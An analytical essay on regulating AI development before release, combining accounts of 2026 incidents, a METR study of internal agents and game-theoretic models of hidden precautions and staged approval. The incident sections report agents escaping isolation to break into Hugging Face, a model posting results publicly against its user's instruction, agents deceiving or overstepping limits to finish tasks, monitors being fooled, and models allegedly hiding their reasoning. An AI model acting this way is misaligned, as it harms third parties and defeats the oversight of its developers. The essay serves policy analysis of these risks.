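# Regulating AI development that regulators see only at release

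## What happens before an AI system is released

Before releasing a large AI model, a company gathers chips and data, trains the model, refines it with further training, tests it and has its own staff use it. Regulators and the public usually learn of the model only when the company offers it to outside users, and by then it may have existed for months.

Large AI models are poorly suited to regulation at the point of sale. Governments regulate many products this way, and it works tolerably well when a product can't hurt anyone before it reaches a buyer. But a developer can profit from an AI model without selling it, and in July 2026 a model that no customer had ever used played the main role in a break-in at another company. A regulator who sees only releases has to infer from them what the developer did beforehand, and has to influence conduct it cannot watch. The question is when such a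 regulator can deter dangerous development, or at least detect it.

### From chips to customers

Developing an AI system starts with acquiring chips and data. The chips are processors that do the arithmetic for neural networks. Frontier developers, which work on the most capable models of their day, either buy chips for their own data centres or rent them from cloud companies. This stage is hard to hide because it costs billions of dollars, a new data centre takes a year or more to build, and chip sellers, builders, cloud companies and electricity suppliers all know something about it. But none of them can tell from a purchase order which model the chips will train, or how carefully the developer will train it.

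Data costs less and is harder to trace. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic, partly describes how the company gathers it. Anthropic collects public web pages with a crawler that website owners can identify, adds private datasets and text generated by other models, and hires workers through outside platforms to compare the model's answers and try to make it misbehave. Each of these outsiders sees only part of the process.

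Next comes the training run, the computation that produces the model's parameters. These are the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. Training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Confusingly, engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip.) As an example with round numbers for current hardware, take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and run them for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute is

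100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the same run costs about $430 million. These assumptions are illustrative and are not any company's actual figures; Anthropic gives neither a FLOP count nor a cost in its description of how it trained Mythos Preview. A cloud company can see that a customer is running a very large job, and an electricity supplier can see how much power it draws, but neither can see the model. Outsiders also don't learn about changes of plan unless the company mentions them. In November 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson told the news site Axios that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

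The first long run, or pre-training, yields a model that continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage uses the same expensive chips and can take weeks. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began reinforcement learning for several research models in May and June 2026 and was testing one of them by early July. Testing overlaps with training, and developers keep several versions of a model. Anthropic, for example, saves snapshots during training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A few outsiders first see the model at this stage, by invitation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations,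 which tested it for risks such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of human control.

Internal use may begin while this work is still going on. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The developer pays for the computing power, and the models write code, run experiments and help to build their successors, which gives the company a reason to prolong internal use. Stix and her co-authors, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect the companies furthest ahead to gain most from automating their own research, and to find it increasingly attractive to keep their best systems from rivals. They forecast that some systems will only ever be used internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and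 colleagues) says that companies usually use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Outsiders mostly learn of this use when the company has something to announce, as when OpenAI revealed in the spring of 2026 that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Release is the last stage, when the developer makes a model available to outsiders. It can be limited to certain users. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. Legislators differ on where internal use ends and release begins. A release has no fixed length, and its running cost and revenue both grow with the number of users. Customers, competitors and regulators can now examine the model's behaviour for the first time, but they still cannot see how the developer made the model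 or what it did with it before release.

### Three routes to harm without a release

Company safety policies and outside testers have long concentrated on the period just before release. The non-profit evaluator METR objected to this practice in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices come before sale because the main danger is to the customer. METR argued that merely possessing a powerful AI model, or using it inside the company, can endanger people who are not customers. It compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which the law requires security long before deployment.

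Theft is the clearest example of a risk that begins before release. A model's weights are a file, and whoever copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The risk begins once there is a model worth stealing, and it persists even if the developer never uses the model. In this respect, training is the least reversible stage. METR pointed out that a company can end the risks of customer access or internal use by stopping either one, but stopping a training run does nothing about the weights that already exist.

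Employees can misuse a model before release without stealing it, because they already have access, often to a version with fewer restrictions than customers will get. One of them might use it for private or ideological ends. METR also raised the political concern that a handful of people could decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. If staff have had the model for two months, a test just before release comes too late to prevent misuse during that time.

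The remaining danger is that a model acts without authorization. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision, may pursue an aim that nobody gave it, or pursue its assigned aim by means that nobody approved. The actions METR listed are sabotaging further AI research, copying the model's own weights to outside machines, and persuading or coercing people. All of these could happen during training, before the company has decided whether to turn the model into a product.

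Security for the weights protects against thieves, access rules and logs protect against misuse by employees, and monitoring protects against unauthorized action by the agents. METR also conceded that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves will not look for a model they have not heard of. A rule that forces companies to publish more about unreleased models weakens that protection, which is one reason to distinguish between telling a regulator and telling the public.

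The 2025 essay based its argument on incentives and what capable models might do, and reported no theft or insider attack. Within eighteen months there were documented cases of unauthorized action.

### Cases from 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of long internal use before release more than of harm. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable, so it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before opening an early version to wide internal use. Staff could use the model from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the public announcement on 7 April. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. For up to six weeks, therefore, a private company had a tool of considerable offensive value in daily use, and a government that was not among the invited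 testers had no official way of knowing. Anthropic judged the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions to be very low, though higher than for earlier models, and acknowledged that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions.

OpenAI had minor incidents during limited internal use of another model, which could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős conjecture. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended staff access after the model took actions that nobody wanted. In one instance, the model got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted results to a public website, although its user had told it to report only to an internal channel. Other researchers had copied the method before OpenAI took the post down. OpenAI wrote new tests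 from these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions, and then restored limited access, all before outsiders learned of the suspension.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, was more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models under reduced safeguards. Agents under test escaped their isolation and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. METR investigated independently and counted about 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned channel, according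 to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, its investigators connected the company's agents with the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day. An OpenAI team had observed an agent using the improvised message channel, and instances of forbidden internet access, as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what these observations meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A duty to tell the regulator everything would not have helped much in June, because the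 people responsible for reporting did not yet understand what they had seen. OpenAI afterwards locked away the model's weights, delayed several training runs and tightened the isolation of its test systems.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). On 24 November Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far stronger than anything they had sold, and that people inside were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Portfolio.hu's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) notes that the Axios account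 contains no comparable series of measurements, so an outsider can hardly judge how serious the employees' worries are. That criticism is fair, and it also describes the position of regulators who see models only at release. If the companies keep future models for internal use only, these regulators will not see them at all.

### METR's study of agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was one attempt to look inside AI companies before anything had publicly gone wrong. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts), and confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report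 for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It assessed the companies over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March, rather than assessing one model at its launch, so the exercise can be repeated on a schedule whether or not anyone releases a model.

The study asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

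- On means, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They did markedly worse where a task called for strategic judgment or stealth.
- On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain lasting power.
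- On opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who worked for some weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also have read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once, which is why METR thought the same feat very hard for a model that reasons in writing.

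METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected that margin to shrink within months. The July break-in involved a later model but is consistent with both findings. Hundreds of agents acted for days before the company stopped them, and OpenAI traced the activity within about a day of starting to investigate.

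The companies could leave the study at any point without the public learning of it, and they could remove confidential details. METR said it had set a fairly high bar for contesting such removals, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. But unlike in some earlier evaluations, the companies had no right to approve the final text. The study's weaker point is its reliance on written reasoning. METR was confident in monitoring because the best models of the time needed to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. By November, Mills's sources were claiming that the newest internal models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the monitors. Nobody has published measurements that would settle the matter, but if the claim is right, the reassuring half of the May findings will not hold for long.

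### Why release may still be the right place for control

Regulators may still be right to concentrate on release. Much of the harm that people fear from AI depends on many people using it. Fraudsters and amateur weapon-makers cannot use a model that a company keeps internal. Once the model is released, millions of people may try it, some of them with bad intentions, so the expected damage rises steeply. A company's staff are few by comparison, and their employer knows who they are. METR itself granted that a framework based on testing before release makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption, and that such testing can prevent harms like cybercrime by customers or the spread of knowledge about weapons.

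Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview supports the case for regulating AI at release. The company restricted the release because it reasoned that the skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers if everyone had them. That decision probably mattered more for computer security worldwide than any earlier one. Release is also convenient to regulate because it happens publicly, on a specific date, and involves a more or less finished model, whereas training produces a series of unfinished versions.

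A regulator that severely restricted internal use would also cut off a source of safety information, and would perhaps delay the discovery of some faults until after release. Through limited internal use, OpenAI found faults that its existing tests had missed, and corrected them before anyone outside had access. The recorded damage from unreleased models also remains small. The Hugging Face agents took a limited amount of data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

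The dispute is about how much of the total danger comes through users. Nearly all of the danger from fraud or help with weapons does, apart from what a thief or an insider could do, so control at release suits those risks. Users account for almost none of the danger from a model that acts without authorization, and the July agents had no outside users. The small damage so far is weak evidence about the future, because it reflects what agents could do in mid-2026 and the fact that they happened to be looking for a way to pass a test. It seems reasonable to keep release as the main checkpoint for misuse by customers, but not to treat it as sufficient. It is harder to say whether a regulator that acts at release can affect what happens before then.

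### The regulator's position in the language of games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, has precise terms for this situation. A player is anyone who makes such choices. Here the players are initially a developer and a regulator. Each player ranks the possible outcomes by a number called the payoff. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do at every point where it might have to move, including points the game may never reach.

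Before releasing an AI system, a developer may or may not have paid for precautions such as testing and security. These precautions are a hidden preparation, meaning a costly step before a visible move that the player who must respond cannot observe. (Economists use the broader term hidden action for anything one party does that another cannot observe.) The regulator sees only the release, and must allow or block it without knowing whether the developer was careful or careless. These two possibilities form an information set, a group of situations that the player who must move cannot tell apart. The regulator has to act the same way in both, so blocking careless releases while allowing careful ones is not among its available strategies.

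What the regulator can do is judge how likely each situation is. A belief is the set of probabilities that a player assigns to the situations within an information set. Beliefs should fit what the others are doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer takes precautions 60 per cent of the time and then always releases, and that in the other 40 per cent it skips them and releases half the time. Careful releases then occur with probability 0.6 and careless ones with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. On seeing a release, the regulator should believe that it is careful with probability

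0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In this example, the release itself is some evidence that a project was careful, because careless projects reach the market less often.

A weak sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and beliefs at each information set that together meet two conditions. First, wherever a player might have to move, the rest of its strategy must be the best available, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. Second, at any point the strategies reach with positive probability, the beliefs must follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above, so that no player is mistaken about the odds there.

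The definition is called "weak" because its second condition leaves some beliefs unrestricted. If the developer's strategy is never to release, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the regulator can hold any belief about an unexpected release. The regulator may assume the worst and plan to block it, and that plan may be what keeps the developer from releasing. Some equilibria depend entirely on such a belief, so the belief's plausibility has to be assessed separately.

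The regulator knows even less when developers can use models internally. If a developer releases nothing, it may have trained nothing, abandoned a project, or been using a powerful model for months. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart, and if its only power is to block releases, it cannot act in any of them.

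## The entry game with hidden preparation

Without internal use, the regulator's problem has the same structure as a standard economics example about two firms. An incumbent has a market to itself, and a challenger is deciding whether to enter. In Osborne and Rubinstein's *Extensive games* (2023), the incumbent can respond to entry with a price war or with cooperation, and a price war is the worst outcome for both firms. The incumbent would like to deter entry by threatening a price war. But once the challenger has entered, the incumbent does better by cooperating, so a challenger who thinks one step ahead ignores the threat and enters.

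In that story the incumbent knows what it is responding to. *ECO316*, Martin Osborne's (2017) slides for a course on applied game theory, considers an incumbent that knows a challenger has entered its industry but does not know how much the challenger has decided to spend on research and development. The challenger can stay out, enter after preparing, or enter without preparing. The incumbent sees only whether the challenger has entered, so the two kinds of entry form one information set.

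### One reply for every belief

Osborne solves two such games, which differ in a single number. The table below shows the first, with the challenger's payoff before the incumbent's. His slides label the moves with letters, which the table replaces with terms from the entry story.

| | Incumbent accepts | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Challenger enters prepared | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
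| Challenger enters unprepared | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

(An unprepared challenger does slightly better here when the incumbent fights, which would be odd for a real firm. The argument does not depend on it.)

Against a prepared challenger, the incumbent gets 1 from accepting and 0 from fighting. Against an unprepared one, it gets 2 from accepting and 1 from fighting. Accepting is better by 1 in both cases, so the incumbent accepts whatever it believes about the challenger's preparation. The challenger can therefore expect 3 from prepared entry, 0 from unprepared entry and 2 from staying out, so it prepares and enters. The incumbent's belief must match this strategy, so it is certain that the challenger has prepared. This is the only weak sequential equilibrium.

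Nash equilibrium, an older and looser concept, allows a second solution. It requires only that no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This holds if the challenger stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entrant. The challenger would get 0 or 1 instead of 2 by entering, and the incumbent loses nothing from a plan it never has to carry out. The threat to fight is empty, however. Economists usually remove empty threats by examining each part of a game that could stand alone as a smaller game. That method fails here because a smaller game has to begin where the player who moves knows what has happened so far, and the incumbent doesn't know. Weak sequential equilibrium does remove the threat, because fighting is not the incumbent's best plan under any belief.

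If the incumbent is going to accept anyway, the challenger may have no reason to prepare. The lecture notes *Incomplete/Imperfect information (time permitting)* describe an entry game in which a challenger can enter ready, enter unready or stay out, and the incumbent never gains by fighting. In the only sensible equilibrium, the challenger enters unready and the incumbent acquiesces. In Osborne's game, however, a challenger that the incumbent accepts gets 3 if prepared and 0 if not, so it prepares even though nobody sees it do so. The outcome in the regulator's case depends on whether the party preparing benefits from preparation that nobody sees.

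### When the reply depends on belief

For his second game, Osborne lowers the incumbent's payoff from accepting an unprepared entrant from 2 to 0 and leaves everything else alone. The incumbent now wants to accept prepared challengers and fight unprepared ones, but it cannot tell them apart. Let q be the probability it assigns to preparation. Then

accepting pays q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q,

fighting pays q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q.

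The incumbent accepts entry if q, the probability it assigns to the entrant being prepared, is above one half, and fights if q is below one half. The game has two equilibrium outcomes. In one, the challenger enters prepared and the incumbent, certain of this, accepts. The challenger gets 3 and the incumbent gets 1. In the other, the challenger stays out and each gets 2. It stays out because the incumbent would fight, believing that an unexpected entrant is at least as likely to be unprepared as prepared. Bayes' rule does not rule out this belief, because no one enters in that equilibrium.

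The opinion still looks weak. A challenger gets 2 by staying out and at most 1 by entering unprepared, so anyone who enters on purpose must have prepared in the hope of getting 3. An incumbent who follows this reasoning accepts, and the outcome in which the challenger stays out no longer holds.

A stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, still allows both outcomes. It permits a belief only if the belief could arise from strategies in which every player occasionally makes every possible move, if only by mistake, with the mistakes becoming ever rarer. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, his graduate course, shows that the outcome with prepared entry passes this test. The outcome with no entry also passes, since the challenger's rare mistakes could be mostly unprepared entries. Sequential equilibrium does exclude beliefs that no behaviour could produce. In another of Osborne's examples, chance selects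 one of two situations with equal probability and neither player sees which, yet the second player puts the odds at three to one when its turn comes. The weak definition permits this belief, but sequential equilibrium excludes it because the first player's move cannot reveal something the first player didn't know.

The lecture notes also include a version of this game in which the incumbent prefers to fight unready entrants and acquiesce to ready ones. They accept the outcome in which the challenger stays out as perhaps reasonable if the incumbent believes that any challenger who enters is unready. Whether that belief is justified depends on what the challenger could gain by skipping the preparation.

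### Hidden actions and hidden types

Many textbook entry games have what economists call a hidden type, a fixed characteristic of a player, rather than a hidden action like preparation, which the player chooses. In the Entry Deterrence games in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen 2005), chance makes the entrant strong or weak with equal probability, and only the entrant knows which it is. The incumbent gets 50 if it colludes with the entrant, 0 if it fights a strong entrant, and X if it fights a weak one.

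When X is 1, the incumbent always does better by colluding than by fighting, so both types enter. When X is 60, it would rather fight weak entrants than collude with them. But if both types enter, fighting brings it 0.5 × 60 = 30 on average, less than the 50 from colluding, so it colludes. There is a second equilibrium in which both types stay out because the incumbent would fight. It believes that an entrant would be strong with a probability of only 0.1, so it would expect 0.9 × 60 = 54 from fighting. Rasmusen calls this equilibrium implausible, since nothing explains why weak firms would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. If the incumbent kept the original odds after an unexpected entry, it would collude, so this equilibrium would not hold. There is also no equilibrium in which only one type enters. For example, if only strong firms entered, the incumbent would collude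 with every entrant, and then the weak firms would enter too.

Osborne's own Ready/Unready game with numerical payoffs also has hidden types, but the preparation is visible. The challenger cannot stay out of the market. It gets 5 if the incumbent acquiesces and 3 if the incumbent fights. Getting ready reduces this payoff by 1 for a strong challenger and by 3 for a weak one. The incumbent gets 1 from acquiescing, 2 from fighting a weak challenger and 0 from fighting a strong one. In one equilibrium, strong challengers get ready, weak ones don't, and the incumbent fights only unready challengers. A strong challenger gets 5 − 1 = 4 by getting ready, which is more than the 3 it would get by staying unready and having to fight. A weak challenger would get only 5 − 3 = 2 by getting ready, so it stays unready and gets 3 from the fight.

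There are also equilibria in which no challenger gets ready. The incumbent then relies only on the original proportion of strong challengers, and acquiesces if it is at least one half. The handout *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information* analyzes the same game with different payoffs for the incumbent, which lower the threshold to one quarter.

An incumbent that faces hidden types can use how common each type is. A regulator that faces a hidden action has no such figure, because the share of careful developers depends on whether being careful benefits them, which depends partly on the regulator. This makes the regulator's task harder in one respect but more hopeful in another, since rules can make a careless developer careful even though they cannot make a weak firm strong. Real developers also differ in type, for example in skill or in how dangerous they think their systems are, but the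 running example omits these differences and treats precautions purely as a choice.

### A developer and a regulator

In this version of the game, the developer is the challenger and the regulator is the incumbent. The developer can develop nothing, or it can develop a system and offer it for release, with or without precautions. The regulator sees the proposed release and either accepts or blocks it. The numbers that follow are hypothetical and serve only to show which comparisons matter.

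Release is worth V = 10 to the developer. Development costs c = 4, and precautions cost k = 2 more. The regulator, whose payoff represents the public interest, gains 3 from a careful release, loses H = 5 from a careless one, and loses e = 1 by blocking. For now, a blocked system earns nothing and harms nobody. The developer's payoff is again listed first.

| | Regulator accepts | Regulator blocks |
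|---|---|---|
| Develops nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Careful release | 4, 3 | −6, −1 |
| Careless release | 6, −5 | −4, −1 |

If the regulator could see the precautions, it would accept a careful release, which gives it 3 rather than the −1 it gets from blocking, and block a careless one, which gives it −1 rather than the −5 it gets from accepting. The developer would then get 4 from a careful release, −4 from a careless one, and 0 from doing nothing. It would therefore take precautions, and the developer would end with 4 and the regulator with 3.

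In fact the regulator sees only the release. Let μ be the probability it assigns to precautions. Accepting pays

3μ − 5(1 − μ) = 8μ − 5,

and blocking pays −1 whatever the truth. The regulator accepts only if 8μ − 5 is at least −1, which means that μ must be at least 1/2. At this point the game resembles Osborne's second one, with the same dividing line at one half.

If the regulator accepts a release with probability a, the developer expects 10a − 6 from a careful release and 10a − 4 from a careless one. The careless release is better by 2, the cost of the precautions, whatever the value of a. Because the regulator cannot see the precautions, they do not raise the chance of acceptance, and the developer never takes them. The regulator would therefore conclude that any release was careless, set μ to zero and block it, and the developer would lose the 4 it had spent. So the developer builds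 nothing, and both sides get 0.

The developer and the regulator would both have preferred the careful release, which gives them 4 and 3. In Osborne's game the corresponding outcome is an equilibrium, because the challenger does better prepared than unprepared if the incumbent accepts. Here the careful release is not an equilibrium, because if the regulator accepts, the developer gets 4 with precautions and 6 without. The remaining equilibrium depends on the regulator believing that an unexpected release would be careless. This belief is much better justified than the one in Osborne's game, because a developer that releases does better without precautions whatever the regulator's policy.

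Promises don't solve this problem, because a careless developer would declare that it had taken precautions just as a careful one would, without penalty, and the regulator would learn nothing. The developer also loses from this, and would give up as much as 4 in payoff for a reliable way to prove its care.

Frontier companies do release models and spend money on precautions, so the example must leave out something important. One possibility is that a careless developer loses something even after approval. If customers would find out and leave, and the developer would lose more than 2 as a result, precautions would be worthwhile even without a regulator. This may well be true for faults that customers notice, but it is less likely for harm that falls on third parties or is hard to trace. The other possibility is that regulators cannot really block a release.

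### When blocking costs too much

The cost of blocking, e, covers more than paperwork. A regulator that blocks a system may have to defend the decision in court, answer to businesses that were counting on the product, and give up whatever good the system would have done. With a general e, the regulator accepts if 8μ − 5 is at least −e, so the belief it needs before accepting is

μ ≥ (5 − e) / 8.

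This requirement is one half at e = 1, one quarter at e = 3, and zero at e = 5. At any e below 5, a regulator that is sure a release is careless still blocks it, and the developer still stays out, so developers do not become gradually bolder as the requirement falls.

If the regulator would lose more than 5 by stopping a careless system, it prefers to bear the harm, so it accepts every system, as the incumbent does in Osborne's first game. The developer knows this and skips precautions. It gets 6 and the regulator gets −5. The same thing happens in the lecture notes' entry game, where an incumbent that never gains by fighting meets an unready challenger.

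A regulator that would lose 6 by blocking a release can still announce that it will block. If developers believed the announcement, none would release a careless system, and the regulator would lose nothing because it would never have to block one. But if a developer releases one anyway, the regulator loses 6 by blocking it and only 5 by allowing it. The threat fails for the same reason as the threat of a price war. The regulator would be better off without the choice, for example if a law prohibited the release of unapproved systems and gave the regulator no discretion to waive the rule.

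Timing also affects the cost of blocking. Before release, a system has no customers to lose it, whereas a recall a year later disrupts everyone who has built on it. Approval in advance is therefore more credible than a power of recall, even if both are equally strong in law. A regulator can benefit from its power without using it often. In the example, lowering the cost of blocking from 6 to 4 improves the regulator's payoff from −5 to 0, even though it blocks no systems. But the power to block can't bring about the careful release, because as long as precautions stay invisible, a credible threat to block keeps careful systems off the market along with careless ones.

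### A test at release

The regulator needs some evidence that differs between careful and careless systems. Suppose it tests every system, blocks those that fail, and accepts those that pass. A careless system fails the test with probability d, and a careful one never fails.

A careful developer gets 10 − 6 = 4, as before. A careless one earns the 10 only if it slips through, so it expects 10(1 − d) − 4 = 6 − 10d. Care pays if 4 is at least 6 − 10d, or

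d ≥ k / V = 2 / 10 = 0.2.

A test that catches only one careless system in five is therefore good enough. A developer who is caught loses the whole value of the release, while skipping precautions saves only their cost, so even a modest chance of being caught outweighs the saving. The cost of development does not affect the condition, because the developer pays it either way. The more valuable the product, the easier the developer is to discipline, and with V = 20 a test that catches one careless system in ten would be enough.

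The regulator's strategy is credible. Given that developers take precautions, the regulator does best to accept systems that pass. A system that fails must have been built without precautions, and the regulator loses 1 by blocking it instead of 5 by accepting it. If blocking meant a loss of more than 5, the regulator would accept even systems that failed, and the test would be useless however accurate it was. A test below the threshold does not help either. At d = 0.1, the developer would still skip precautions, the regulator would still distrust a system that passed, and nothing would reach the market.

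Above the threshold, the good outcome is possible but not certain. The regulator might distrust even systems that pass and block them all, in which case developers stay out and never give it a reason to change its mind. As in Osborne's second game, there are two possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on belief. How far the distrust is justified depends on the quality of the test. If d = 0.5, a careful developer breaks even when the regulator accepts 60 per cent of the systems that pass, but a careless one, which passes only half the time, needs 80 per cent. Whenever releasing a system is worthwhile, releasing it with precautions is therefore more profitable, so a regulator that sees an unexpected release should assume care. This argument works for any d above one third.

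When d is between 0.2 and one third, the distrust is harder to dismiss, and there is also a mixed equilibrium that is worse for the regulator than no releases. At d = 0.25, for instance, developers might take precautions three times in seven, while the regulator accepts 80 per cent of the systems that pass. Careful and careless developers would then both expect a payoff of 2. Half of the systems that passed would come from careful developers, and the regulator would lose 1 on average for each system it had to judge. A regulator with a test of that quality would benefit from publishing its rule and keeping to it, so that developers know it will accept any system that passes.

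Real tests also fail some careful systems. If that happens with probability f, a careful developer expects 10(1 − f) − 6, and care does at least as well as carelessness only if d − f is at least 0.2. If f exceeds 0.4, careful developers will stay out. False alarms also make the regulator's threat to block failed systems less credible. If the rule works and every developer is careful, every failure is a false alarm, and the regulator will be tempted to overlook it. Once developers expect that, they will stop taking precautions. A regulator with an imperfect test therefore has to block failed systems even when it suspects that they are fine.

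How large d can be depends on the precaution. If a developer skipped the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, a tester can find out by making such requests. If it left the model's weights poorly protected for three months, the finished model will behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so a test at release cannot reveal the lapse, and d for that precaution is close to zero. Inspection during training might reveal it.

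### Approval in two stages

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make the best formal case for controlling AI at release. They assume that nobody knows at first how harmful a new system will be, and that developers are more optimistic about this than the rest of society. A regulator can learn more by letting a limited number of people use the system, or by having experts attack it. The question is whether taxes or permits make better use of such testing.

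Their model has two periods and a population of N people. Each user gains something from the system, and each additional user imposes a small harm on everybody. The developer can charge users for their gain but bears only one person's share of the harm. In an invented example, a million people could use a system, each would gain $10, and each user would cost every other person a hundredth of a cent. One more user then adds $10 of benefit and about $100 of harm. The developer still releases the system, because it can charge for the $10 and bears only a hundredth of a cent of the harm.

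The standard remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the damage it does to others. If the developer pays for all the damage after it occurs and expects as much damage as society does, its interests match society's. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little. If it thinks the damage will be a tenth of what the regulator expects, the tax has a tenth of the intended effect on its decisions, and a developer that expects no damage ignores the tax. The regulator could instead charge in advance according to its own estimate, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But it would have to know the developer's opinion, which is a hidden type in the terms used earlier, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are, since pessimists would pay less.

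Guerreiro and colleagues show that permits avoid the problem. In the first stage, the regulator looks at how uncertain the harm is. If the uncertainty is small relative to the benefits, it allows full release at once. Otherwise it permits a trial and sets the maximum number of users. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The limits are the same for every developer, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them privately thinks. In the model this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society, which no tax at a fixed rate per user does when the developer's opinion is private. (A tax that confiscated all revenue from excess users would also work, but that amounts to a permit.)

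The size of the trial follows from a trade-off. Each extra participant adds expected harm now and makes it more likely that the trial will reveal something useful. The model gives the probability of learning from µ₁ participants as (µ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the number that guarantees a result and α, a number below one, describes how quickly smaller trials lose their value. The best trial has

µ₁ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

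participants, up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ is the expected benefit per person of being able to decide later with better information, divided by the expected net harm per participant now. Take, again purely for illustration, a million potential users, κ = 10,000, α = 1/2 and Λ = 0.01. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the regulator should allow 2,500 participants. The trial would produce an answer with probability one half. A developer left to itself would choose a larger trial, because it counts less of the harm and expects better results.

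One precedent is the "regulatory sandbox" that the British Financial Conduct Authority set up in 2015, in which firms try out new financial products on limited groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. Regulators of self-driving cars have likewise permitted pilot programmes in defined areas before wider use. Anthropic's offer of Mythos Preview to selected organisations looked much like a first stage, except that the company set the limits itself.

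Staged approval also fits the running example, although Guerreiro and his co-authors study uncertain harm rather than hidden carelessness. A trial is one way to get a useful d. Suppose it involves 2 per cent of the eventual users and exposes a careless system with probability 0.25. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a careless system does at most 0.1 of harm to the public during the trial, compared with 5 on full release. Leaving aside the small revenue from the trial, the developer expects 10 × 0.75 − 4 = 3.5 if it is careless and 4 if it takes precautions, so it takes them. The regulator needn't commit to anything in advance, because at each stage of the model it does what is best given what it knows at that point.

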